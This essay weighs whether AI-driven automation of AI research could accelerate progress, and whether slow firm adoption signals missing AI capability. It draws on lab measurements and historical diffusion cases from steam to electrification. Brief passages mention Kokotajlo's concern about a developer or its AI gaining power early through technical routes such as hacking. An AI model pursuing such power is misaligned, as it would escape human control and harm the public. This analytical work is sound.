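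In a simplified version of their model, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient then provides twice as much research effort. Let $r$ be the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Every doubling of efficiency takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the one before, and twice as much effort is available to do it, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

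$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2}$$

Progress speeds up only if $r$ is greater than 1, which means that each doubling of research effort more than doubles the level of software. If the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, the next three take:

| Return to research, $r$ | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
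| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

In the bottom row, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 41 months. Some other limit would stop this first, but a laboratory on that path could make several years' progress in one year.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the return to research is about 1, which is the boundary value. Software efficiency has roughly tripled every year, and so have the numbers of researchers and chips devoted to improving it.

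AI doesn't yet do all the research, so they also ask how much each improvement in AI adds to research effort. They measure improvement in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Past models suggest that software has to become about 15% more efficient to gain one point. With a return of 1, each point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey about a similarly recent model, Anthropic staff reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. This is a productivity gain of 9% per point, well below 15%, and the economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

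Small changes to the inputs can reverse this result. In one estimate that the paper cites, software efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would put the return to research at about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%. The 9% is also an average over 16 points. If the last eight points produced the whole gain, the recent figure would be 19%. But if staff were really only twice as productive, the average would be about 4%.

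So the calculation gives little reason to feel safe. Two of the researchers who made it wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the estimates were "very loose" and that they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. They were least certain about the extent to which better models speed up the search for better software, which AI companies are best placed to measure.

### Measurements from inside the companies

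In February 2026, Amodei told Patel he guessed that coding models made Anthropic's progress 15–20% faster overall, up from about 5% six months earlier. Patel asked why no company had turned the best coding model into a lasting lead, since he saw Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind swapping places every few months. Amodei replied that a 5% gain had been too small to matter and that the advantage was only starting to grow. He added that some rivals were using Anthropic's models too.

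In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). A METR investigation that ran from August to October found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with a wide margin of error, and ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026).

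If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress, the company would be advancing at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI makes its progress about 1.7 times as fast. That fits the company's statement in August. This speedup of about 70% is much larger than the 15–20% Amodei gave in February, though his figure was a guess and METR used a different method.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defending the cuts on the grounds that the details could show other developers how to go faster. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the gain, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

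Anthropic and OpenAI have also measured how much of the research AI can do without close direction. Anthropic's index uses a scale from Epoch AI, on which AI "leads" if it completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, based on Slack messages and other internal records. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete real research tasks on their own, with tasks grouped by how long they would take a person.

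| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads | under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| OpenAI tasks of 2–4 hours that agents complete | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| OpenAI tasks of 4–8 hours that agents complete | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |

These shares do not measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work and took up no human time, and people did the rest at their old pace, Amdahl's law implies that the whole would be only 1.35 times as fast. The amount of code produced is an even worse guide to research speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code by May. Engineers were merging about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, yet three months later the company did not believe its research was going even twice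 as fast.

Staff opinion is another unreliable measure. In informal Slack polls at Anthropic in October, some employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Patel reminded Amodei of an earlier trial in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI but were actually about 20% less productive. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) warns that such surveys rarely produce well-calibrated answers.

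OpenAI more usefully asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. This implies that they think the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, since they value 60% of the team with agents as much as the whole team without them. The match with the Anthropic figure is probably a coincidence, and the trade was hypothetical. Still, people may think harder when they have to say what they would give up than when they answer a Slack poll.

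### What the failures at the laboratories reveal

In AI research, at least, the shortfall reading is right about the present. AI companies have every reason to give AI the work it can profitably do, so if the lag reading explained everything, AI would already be doing most of their work. But OpenAI's agents still fail more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and slow procurement can't explain those failures. METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

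OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Anthropic says that as its employees gain experience, they move from fixing a fault someone has pointed out, to working out how to investigate a problem, to deciding which problems deserve a team's time. A company would most like help with that last kind of work, but success at it is also the hardest to measure. Models have made some progress there too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which a model made better research decisions than the human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

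Even AI companies show some diffusion lag. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September, while the heaviest-using tenth each used at least $23,000 worth. Unless a much better model reached the researchers that month, a good part of the increase must have come from people finding more uses for the models they already had. At Anthropic, people now struggle to review all the code that Claude writes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That bottleneck is partly due to Claude's limitations, since more dependable code would need less review.

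This evidence supports Patel less than it first appears to. The shortfalls he described are real, but at OpenAI the success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months. Over the same period, the share of firms using AI, as measured by the Census Bureau, rose by only a few percentage points, so the Census figures alone would not have shown most of the change.

### Could a system that can't learn on the job do research?

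Patel's main complaint about today's models, that they can't learn on the job, seems to apply strongly to research. A good researcher remembers which ideas failed and why, and develops a sense of which experiments are worth the computing time. If every AI researcher starts each project from someone else's notes instead of its own experience, a company could have thousands of competent assistants but no one able to decide what to research.

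But Patel makes an exception for software, and much of AI research consists of writing and testing code. A developer can also record every experiment its agents run. The objection therefore applies mainly to choosing research directions. People could keep doing that while AI did the rest, which would speed up research without fully automating it.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that an AI good only at improving benchmark scores might, in doing so, discover how to build models that learn from few examples and keep learning after release. AI would then gain the ability Patel considers essential through automated research, and this could happen while most firms still found the available models inadequate. Cunningham and colleagues do not estimate how likely this is.

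### Chips and experiments

AI researchers would need to run experiments to answer some questions. By one estimate, experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024, and final training runs used the other 10%. If a developer replaced 1,000 people with a million AI researchers and bought no more chips, most of the new researchers would be waiting for computing power to run their experiments. Better researchers might waste fewer experiments, but economists' attempts to measure how far extra thinking can replace experiments have been inconclusive.

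Better software may also need more chips to be of any use. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability $C$ depends on software efficiency $A$ and training compute $T$ as follows:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

With $T$ at 10, raising $A$ from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising $A$ from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer gets more chips. Good evidence that past software improvements helped large training runs more than small ones suggests that gains from software can depend on having more chips. But developers were adding chips the whole time, so they had good reason to look for improvements that worked best at large scale. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for different ones.

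A third limit could end an acceleration soon after it began. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, training would still require half as much computing power as before. The economists expect such "growth spurts" because AI will probably be much better at some parts of model training than at others.

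### Does progress depend on the rest of the economy?

Some researchers think AI progress depends mostly on better data. If the missing data can come only from real offices and hospitals, as Narayanan argues for some kinds of work, AI development can't get far ahead of adoption. Revenue from customers also pays for developers' chips. Cunningham and colleagues include both connections in a fuller version of their model, where more output brings more data and computing power, which bring better AI. They expect this feedback through the wider economy to be slower than the feedback inside a laboratory.

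Only a tiny share of the world's workers do AI research, so automating their jobs would add little to output directly. Most of the economic gain from AI would have to come from its use in ordinary work. This is a good reply to anyone who expects automated research alone to make the world rich. It is a weaker reply to Kokotajlo, who is concerned with what one developer or its AI could do before the world gets rich.

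The distinction between narrow and broad capabilities is a bigger problem for Kokotajlo. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, research can accelerate using only the narrow abilities that improve algorithms, while the broad abilities that most jobs require improve slowly. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, and expect it to show up in software, mathematics and other work that a computer can check. Such an AI might be very good at hacking long before it could run a political faction. Kokotajlo's routes that rely on technical power would then be available early, but it might be years before the ones that rely on handling people were.

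Forecasts of how soon this could happen vary widely. In a 2025 METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that the growth of effective computing power, which counts better software as well as more chips, would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts are of different events, and the 2025 forecasters had not seen this year's data.

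Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may be a poor way to track the automation of AI research. One measure they propose is how AI companies divide their research spending between people and capital such as chips. If AI is replacing researchers, the share that goes to people should fall. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. It didn't give the starting share, which was probably very small, but this kind of internal adoption could speed up AI research even if AI companies gained no new customers.

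## Whether firms leave profitable technology unused

Low adoption is evidence that AI lacks abilities, as Patel infers, only if firms are quick to adopt profitable technology. AI is a poor test of this because people disagree about how profitable it is. Economists have run better tests with more ordinary technologies, by giving firms something of measurable value and waiting to see which firms used it.

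### Free advice in India, a free die in Pakistan

In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free management consulting to only 17 textile firms around Mumbai, with 28 plants between them, but the firms were large. They averaged about 270 employees, which put them in the top 1% of Indian manufacturers by size. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*, consultants spent a month assessing every plant. They then spent four months in the plants of 11 randomly chosen firms, helping managers introduce 38 practices that were standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as recording quality defects every day and paying bonuses for good work.

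Productivity in those plants rose by about 17% within a year, and the researchers estimated the extra profit at $325,000 per plant per year. The consultants charged the project a reduced rate of $75,000 per plant, according to the Innovation Growth Lab. Even at four times that price, the extra profit would have covered the fee within a year.

Many owners had never heard of the less common practices, such as daily factory meetings. They knew about others, such as tracking defects, but apparently didn't believe these would raise profits. Competition didn't correct the mistake, and Bloom and colleagues suggest this was because managers at better-run firms had too little time to expand and take business from rivals.

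Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, revisited the plants nine years after the experiment. Many of the practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread to other firms. The original plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, though according to a World Bank blog post on the follow-up, they were still 19.7 percentage points ahead of the control plants.

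The most common explanations for dropping a practice were that a manager had left or that directors were short of time. This suggests that the profit estimate may have missed the cost of directors' time. If a practice works only while a director supervises it, and the director has more valuable work to do, the firm may be giving up less profit than it seems.

That objection has less force in Pakistan, where the technology was a metal cutting die. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, studied Sialkot, a city where about 135 firms make 30 million footballs a year. Workers there use dies to cut the balls' pentagons from sheets of artificial leather. The researchers designed a die that fits more pentagons onto each sheet, using a pattern they had seen in a YouTube video of a Chinese factory, according to NBER's *Organizational Barriers to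 Adoption of New Technology* (2015). The new die cut total costs by about 1%. With profit margins averaging 8%, that would raise a typical firm's profits by more than a tenth.

In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 firms, its value in cash ($300) to another 18, and nothing to 79. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. One of the city's largest firms, which had received nothing, had also adopted the die and bought 40 of them, so the design evidently worked.

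More than 90% of the firms paid their cutters by the piece, and the new die slowed cutters down, at least while they were learning to use it. Cutters would therefore earn less while the owner kept the savings, and some cutters told owners that the die was no good. The firm that bought 40 dies paid its workers a monthly salary plus a bonus.

To test this explanation, the researchers randomly split the 31 surviving firms that had received the die into two groups. At each firm in one group, they offered a cutter and a printer about a month's pay each for showing the owner that they could use the die. The other group got only a reminder and an offer of another demonstration. Each group had 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of the 13 in the bonus group had adopted it, and none in the other group had. The two bonuses totaled $270, less than the $413 the median firm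 stood to save every month, yet most owners had not changed how they paid their workers. They may not have thought of doing so, or may have decided it wasn't worth the trouble.

In August 2013, 30 firms in Sialkot weren't using the die they had been given for free. Someone applying Patel's reasoning would have wrongly concluded that it didn't save money. Both experiments had small samples, and American firms may face stiffer competition than Indian ones. But slow adoption isn't limited to poor countries. Atkin and colleagues cite a classic study in which half of the major American iron and steel firms took more than ten years to adopt by-product coke ovens, though all of them eventually did.

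Office workers may have a similar reason to play down AI, since a clerk is best placed to tell a manager how much of the clerk's job it can do. But a clerk can also use AI quietly and keep the time it saves, which a football cutter could not do with the die. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of American firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function, and that some workers used it without their firm formally adopting it. In both cases the owner sees less benefit than the technology could provide.

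### When profit set the pace

In his 1957 study of hybrid corn, Zvi Griliches found a much closer link between profit and adoption. He fitted logistic curves to the share of corn land that American farmers planted with hybrid seed in different regions. The speed $r$ and ceiling $K$ of adoption were generally higher where the new seed was more profitable. The South started late largely because seed companies had to breed hybrids for each region's growing conditions and went first to the markets where they expected to earn the most. Slow adoption in Alabama was therefore mostly a sign that nobody was yet selling seed suited to the state.

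A farmer could plant a few acres of hybrid corn next to the old variety and compare them at harvest. The farmer also made the decision, did the work and kept the profit. The owners in Mumbai had no such comparison, and the workers in Sialkot had reason to spoil one. Profitable technology seems to spread quickly when decision-makers can see the profit and workers share in it.

AI meets these conditions in some uses but not in others. A freelance programmer who tries a coding assistant is in the farmer's position. A bank that wants to reorganise its loan department around AI faces the problems of the firms in both Mumbai and Sialkot.

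### What firms do with AI once they have it

American firms mostly use AI as a tool to help their staff. Bonney and colleagues analysed answers from about 117,000 businesses, although only about 10% of those surveyed replied. Among firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. The most common was sales and marketing, at 52%, and few firms used AI in production, distribution or sourcing. Two-thirds used AI only to help people with tasks, and of those that had replaced tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number. Only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of AI.

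Job cuts were more common where firms used AI in more functions and invested more in changing their operations. Once the researchers accounted for those two factors, they found no significant link between job cuts and employees' use of AI for their own tasks. This is what one would expect under the lag reading, in which the effects come from reorganisation rather than access to a chatbot. Firms that used AI more broadly also performed better, but AI may not be the cause, because successful firms can better afford to experiment.

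Firms also keep finding uses for AI after they buy it. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) examined records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to organisations. The amount of text it produced rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. For firms that already had it by June 2025, the amount rose nearly fourfold, so they accounted for about half of the growth.

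The timing of that growth is harder to explain under the lag reading. Use accelerated in early 2026 among firms from every period of adoption. If each firm were gradually learning to use the technology, use would have accelerated a similar time after purchase, and so on different dates for early and late buyers. Something must have affected them all at once, most likely a better model or a new feature. Newer models may also write longer answers, which would inflate the count without anyone getting more work done. All five researchers were OpenAI employees or paid contractors, though this finding does little to support the company's claim that customers are neglecting abilities they already have.

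### The same model in different firms

If two firms use the same model and only one benefits, the model's weaknesses can't be the whole explanation. Chatterji and colleagues found that firms differed widely in how much they used ChatGPT and for what. Among American public companies, the median buyer of ChatGPT Enterprise had revenue of about $2.3 billion, compared with $210 million for the median non-buyer. Before their purchase, buyers also tended to spend more on research and on administration and sales, which the researchers treat as a rough measure of organisational capability. That fits the theory that a general-purpose technology needs complementary investment. But the study did not measure productivity, so it doesn't show that some firms benefited more than others. The heaviest users had higher revenue per employee, but they may have had it before they bought any AI.

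Even unequal results would not prove that the weaker firm was badly organised, because the two firms may have different work to do. Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026), in *The Directions of Technical Change*, model a worker who can use AI only by spending time supervising it. The worker gains from using it if

$$\chi\,(p \cdot t) > \varrho$$

Here $t$ is the mix of tasks that the AI performs, and $\chi$ is how much of that mix it completes per hour of supervision. The prices $p$ give the value of a little more of each task in that job, and $\varrho$ is the value of what the worker could produce in the same hour without AI. A model can be better than the worker at the tasks it does and still not be worth using if the job needs more of other tasks.

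Suppose a wholesaler's clerks do nothing but reconcile invoices, at speeds spread evenly between 18 and 22 an hour. If a clerk supervising AI can get 18 invoices done in an hour, none of the clerks has a reason to use it. At 20 invoices, half of them do, and at 22, all of them do. A 22% improvement in the AI therefore raises the share of clerks using it from zero to 100%.

While the figure is 20, the model helps the slower half of the clerks but not the faster half, and nobody is making a mistake. Differences between users are therefore weaker evidence of lag than they seem. The example also weakens the shortfall reading, because almost nobody would use a model just short of the threshold, so an observer could easily mistake a small shortfall for a large one. However, the example leaves out conflicts between workers and owners, which mattered more in Sialkot than the die's technical merits.

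### Whether well-run firms reach the same limit

If the best-organised firms all get stuck at the same point, the obstacle is probably the AI. AI developers are the closest examples of such firms, and the failures of their own agents are good evidence that AI still falls short, though by a shrinking margin. But AI research is not typical office work, so this evidence may not apply to most firms.

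The evidence from ordinary companies points more towards lag. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies of AI at work. Programmers on open-source projects, who largely choose what to do, shifted their time from managing projects to writing code once they had AI. Traditional companies often changed little about how they were organised, even when individual employees became more productive. Where this happened, the AI was evidently good enough to be useful, but the company had not yet worked out what to do with the time saved.

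Neither comparison shows how much of a typical office job AI could take over in a well-run company. To find out, researchers would need to rank ordinary firms by management quality, give them the same models, and see whether the best-managed firms kept improving on the others or levelled off at a similar point.

### Software, finance and shops

Software development is the clearest case of fast adoption. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, studied businesses that connect Anthropic's Claude models directly to their own systems. Coding was among their most common uses. Across all their uses, businesses handed the task to Claude instead of working through it with the model 77% of the time, compared with about half in Anthropic's chat app. They were not very sensitive to price, and their more common tasks tended to cost more than their less common ones.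 These are Anthropic's figures about its own early customers, but they suggest that firms adopt a model quickly, and pay for it, when it suits the work.

The same researchers found that businesses needed to give the model the right background information before it could do complex work. Some would first have to do expensive work on their records. This fits Patel's point that a codebase gives programming a head start.

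Regulation might be expected to separate fast sectors from slow ones, but it does so poorly. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives these shares for early May 2026:

| Sector | Firms using AI | Firms expecting to use it within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 39.7% | about 42% |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | about 39% |
| All sectors | 19.8% | 20–23% |
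| Retail | about 14% | about 17% |

Finance is one of the most heavily regulated industries in America, and its firms are more than twice as likely as shops to use AI. What the two leading sectors share is that most of their work consists of handling information. (The information sector also includes publishers and broadcasters, so its figure is not a measure of software firms alone.)

Rules probably affect how deeply firms use AI more than whether they use it at all. A bank counts as a user if its analysts draft memos with a chatbot, even if it would never let AI approve a loan. The wait can be much longer when a company wants AI to do a whole regulated job, as it was for Waymo's driverless taxis, though much of that delay came from making the cars drive safely.

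### Firms that never decided

Most firms that don't buy AI seem never to have judged whether it is worth having, although revealed preference treats them as having rejected it. BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* reports official figures for European Union businesses with at least ten employees. In 2025, 11.1% had considered AI and decided against it. Far more than a quarter did not use AI, so most of those without it had never decided against it. Some were surely right not to bother. In a study of euro-area firms, smaller companies were more likely to see AI as irrelevant to their work, according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026).

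About 70% of the businesses that had decided against AI cited a lack of expertise. Firms in the euro-area study that used little or no AI also named missing skills more often than any other barrier. Missing skills ordinarily slow the adoption of a tool, because the firm has to train someone to use it or hire someone who already can. But an owner who knows nothing about bookkeeping can still hire a bookkeeper. If AI could take over a job as a new employee does, it would bring the expertise with it, so these findings also suggest that AI can't yet do that.

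### New firms with nothing to reorganise

A new company has no old workflows to change, no scattered archive to organize and no staff with a reason to resist AI. If AI can already do most of an office job cheaply, new firms should be able to exploit it before established firms adapt. For example, if staff account for 70% of a bookkeeping business's costs, a newcomer whose AI does 80% of the staff's work at a tenth of the cost would save 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about half of the total. It could charge far less than its competitors, and customers would only have to send their receipts to a different firm.

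Founders appear to be building different kinds of company. Chatterji and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kim and Koning, which found that start-ups built around AI are smaller than comparable firms, with fewer layers of management and a larger share of engineers. But a small staff doesn't show that a company is taking customers from older ones, and there is still no good evidence on whether these start-ups are doing so.

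Displacement may be slow, since badly run textile firms in the Indian experiment survived for years alongside better ones. Newcomers also need time to win customers' trust, and in some fields they need a licence. But if the better Indian firms didn't expand because their managers lacked time, AI that could do a manager's job would remove that obstacle. A lack of displacement is therefore weak evidence about AI that only helps managers, and stronger evidence about AI that could replace them.

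Hiring at new firms may be more informative. If a bookkeeping start-up built around AI still hires clerks in 2028, old habits within the company can't be the reason.

### Tools and substitutes for workers

Patel's premise mostly fails for tools. Thirty of 35 firms left a free and profitable die unused for 15 months, and the Indian owners passed up much larger gains for longer. AI usually requires more adjustment than a football die, so a company's failure to reorganise around AI is very weak evidence about what AI can do. The premise is more accurate for tools that one person can try, judge and profit from, as farmers could with hybrid corn and programmers can with coding assistants.

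The premise that firms adopt profitable technology holds up better when the technology substitutes for workers. On online freelance markets, clients buy a finished piece of work and don't have to reorganise anything to get it from a machine. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand there fell by 20–50% for skills that AI could easily replace, such as writing and translation. These buyers took the savings within a few years at most. The fact that employers still pay clerks is therefore some evidence that AI can't yet do a clerk's whole job for less than the wage, though it is not conclusive, because a freelance translation is much easier to specify and hand over than a job.

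Patel's argument is therefore sound about what AI can't do today, but it doesn't show how long that will last. Use of AI can jump after a small improvement in what it can do, so the number of clerks still employed is a poor guide to when AI will be able to replace them.

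## Whether earlier technologies spread slowly because they were still improving

Narayanan cites factories as a precedent for a decades-long lag, since they took about 40 years to reorganise around electric motors. The comparison assumes that the technology was finished and factory owners were slow to use it. If motors and the electricity supply were poor for much of that time, many owners were right to wait, and the lag mostly reflects how long engineers took to make electric power worth adopting.

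Technologies can spread slowly because of *friction* or *immaturity*. Friction is whatever holds users back once a technology is good enough for them, such as the need to reorganise, missing skills or old equipment that still works. Immaturity means that early versions aren't worth adopting for most users, even well-run ones. The experiments in India and Pakistan isolated friction, because the management practices and the cutting die were already finished products. Steam engines, electric motors and tractors kept improving for decades while they spread, so it is much harder to tell how much each cause delayed them.

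Earlier technologies usually spread slowly. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, Manuelli and Seshadri (2014) cite research on the 10–90 lag, which is the time a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% diffusion. The lag was 15 years for one group of 21 innovations and between 15 and 30 years for most of another 265. Steam locomotives took 54 years. For a logistic curve with speed $r$, the lag is $2\ln 9 / r$. The two curves that fit the Census figures for AI have speeds of 0.50 and 0.69 a year, which imply lags of about nine and six years. That would be quick by comparison, but the figures count a firm as an AI user if it has used AI just once in two weeks.

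Other studies measure adoption from the date of invention. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, who examined 15 technologies in 166 countries, found in 2010 that countries had adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, and newer ones sooner than older ones. That average includes both the years spent improving a technology and the years people took to adjust to it. The personal computer is a flawed precedent for the same reason. Appel and colleagues note that the first mass-market model reached early adopters in 1981 and that most American homes didn't have a computer until 20 years later. By then computers were far better, and their owners could use them to go online.

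### Slow adoption with no friction at all

Suppose a technology has a quality of 1 when it first goes on sale, and its quality grows by 10% a year. Users differ in how good it has to be before it pays. Their requirements are spread evenly between 1 and 5, and every user adopts on the day the technology meets the requirement, at no cost and with no delay. After $t$ years the share who have adopted is

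$$A(t) = \frac{1.1^t - 1}{4}$$

until it reaches 100%. Half of the users have adopted when quality reaches 3, which takes about 11.5 years, and the last one adopts when it reaches 5, after about 17. The 10–90 lag is 12.5 years, not far below the 15 years for the 21 innovations. Nobody in this economy is stodgy, badly organised or short of skills.

The adoption curve in this example gets steeper and then stops abruptly because users' quality requirements are evenly spread. If most users needed moderate quality and only a few needed very low or very high quality, adoption would follow the usual S-curve.

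Exactly the same curve could arise in an economy where the technology has a quality of 5 from the first day, but firms take between 0 and 17 years to reorganise around it. We could better tell the two economies apart if we knew whether late adopters bought a much better technology than the one they had passed up, and whether new firms, which have nothing to reorganise, also waited.

In the frictionless economy, users adopt much sooner when quality improves faster. If quality grew by 50% a year instead of 10%, half the users would adopt within 2.7 years and all within four. The adoption lag of a slowly improving technology would then be a poor guide to the lag of one that improves quickly.

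### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. According to Crafts's *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003), steam did not match water as a source of power in Britain until 1830, when steam engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital stock. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, and agriculture had hardly begun to use it.

Crafts blames the engine. Watt's design worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal, and water power remained cheaper for many purposes. Coal consumption per horsepower-hour fell as follows (Crafts's text gives these figures per year, which must be a slip):

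| Engine | Coal per horsepower-hour |
|---|---|
| Newcomen engines, before Watt | 30 lb |
| Watt's engine | 12.5 lb |
| High pressure, mid-nineteenth century | 5 lb |
| Very high pressure, early twentieth century | 2 lb |

Cornish tin mines began using high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century because coal was very expensive in Cornwall. The engines weren't profitable for textile mills until after the invention of the Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s. This roughly matches the frictionless example, where each user adopts the technology once it is good enough for their circumstances.

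Crafts (2004) found that steam power contributed little to British growth before 1830, by which time the industrial revolution was well under way. He found that steam had its greatest effect about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

American manufacturers responded to the cost of steam power much faster than a hundred-year lag would suggest. Steam became cheaper than water power in most places only in the 1850s, and it overtook water in total horsepower about a decade later, in the 1860s.

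But total horsepower can shift to steam because new mills choose it, even while the owners of old mills keep their water wheels. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, cites a 2024 study by Hornbeck and colleagues, who found that steam spread slowly in American manufacturing and emphasised the cost of switching and the money already sunk in water power. So the immaturity of steam engines explains most of the delay in the century after Watt, but some of the delay in existing mills came from these costs.

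### A motor on every machine

Electrification is a harder case. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David 1990) made it a standard comparison for computers. In 1899, electric motors provided less than 5% of the power capacity for driving machinery in American factories, and 3% of homes had electric light. The factory share rose to 25% in 1909, just over 50% in 1919 and about 78% in 1929.

In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) describes how the use of motors changed over those years. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned shafts that ran along the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

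Factories first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. Under the next arrangement, *group drive*, each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines, so a department could run or stop independently of the others. *Unit drive* then gave each machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts.

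Electric drive offered factories larger benefits than saving energy. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20–25%, but energy made up only 0.5–3% of the cost of producing a unit of output, so even the largest saving would have lowered total costs by only 0.75%. Unit drive brought larger gains because owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, use overhead cranes, and move a machine without disturbing the machines around it. Professor F. B. Crocker reported in 1901 that output often rose by 20–30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. His figures came from manufacturers who had made the change and may have been keen to praise it.

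Factories were slow to electrify partly because the technology was still immature. Before 1885 most electric motors had less than one horsepower. In the early 1890s steam was still cheaper for factories that needed a lot of power, and most engineers advised against separate motors for all but the largest machines. A separate motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load, so giving each machine its own could require five to seven times as much motor capacity as having groups of machines share motors. The supply of electricity also had to improve. According to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999), electrification gained momentum only after 1914–17, when regional utilities' prices fell substantially in real terms.

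David and Wright nevertheless warn against blaming the whole delay on the supply. They attribute the slow pace before the 1920s largely to old factories that still worked, which it didn't pay to replace. Devine's examples support them. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with workshops in six wings, a layout that would have been very awkward to drive from a single central shaft. By then a company with an empty site could get a good deal out of electricity. Twelve years later, three-quarters of the power capacity in American factories was still not electric. (Many early adopters of group drive were near cheap water power, however, so an empty site elsewhere might have been less promising.)

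Unlike the football makers in Sialkot, the owners of old factories weren't necessarily passing up profits. Someone who saw the 25% figure in 1909 could reasonably have concluded that switching to electric motors didn't yet pay for most existing factories, but would have been wrong to conclude that the motors couldn't run a factory.

Damron was able to compare individual plants, using reports that North Carolina manufacturers made to the state. The share of cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926, and plants that electrified increased their output and productivity relative to plants that didn't. He found three patterns among the plants that held back:

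- Plants that ran on water were slower to electrify than plants that ran on steam, which Damron attributes to the money already sunk in water power. Their owners also had cheap power to give up.
- Plants owned by individuals or partnerships were slower than those owned by corporations, probably because it was harder for them to raise the money.
- Plants within 30 km of a hydropower site were more likely to electrify. Beyond that distance, being closer made no difference.

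Sunk investment and lack of money are forms of friction, but distance from a power station is closer to immaturity. The owner of a remote mill couldn't buy good electric power at a reasonable price, much as farmers in Alabama couldn't yet buy suitable hybrid corn. A motor of the same quality was therefore practical in one town but not yet practical 50 km away.

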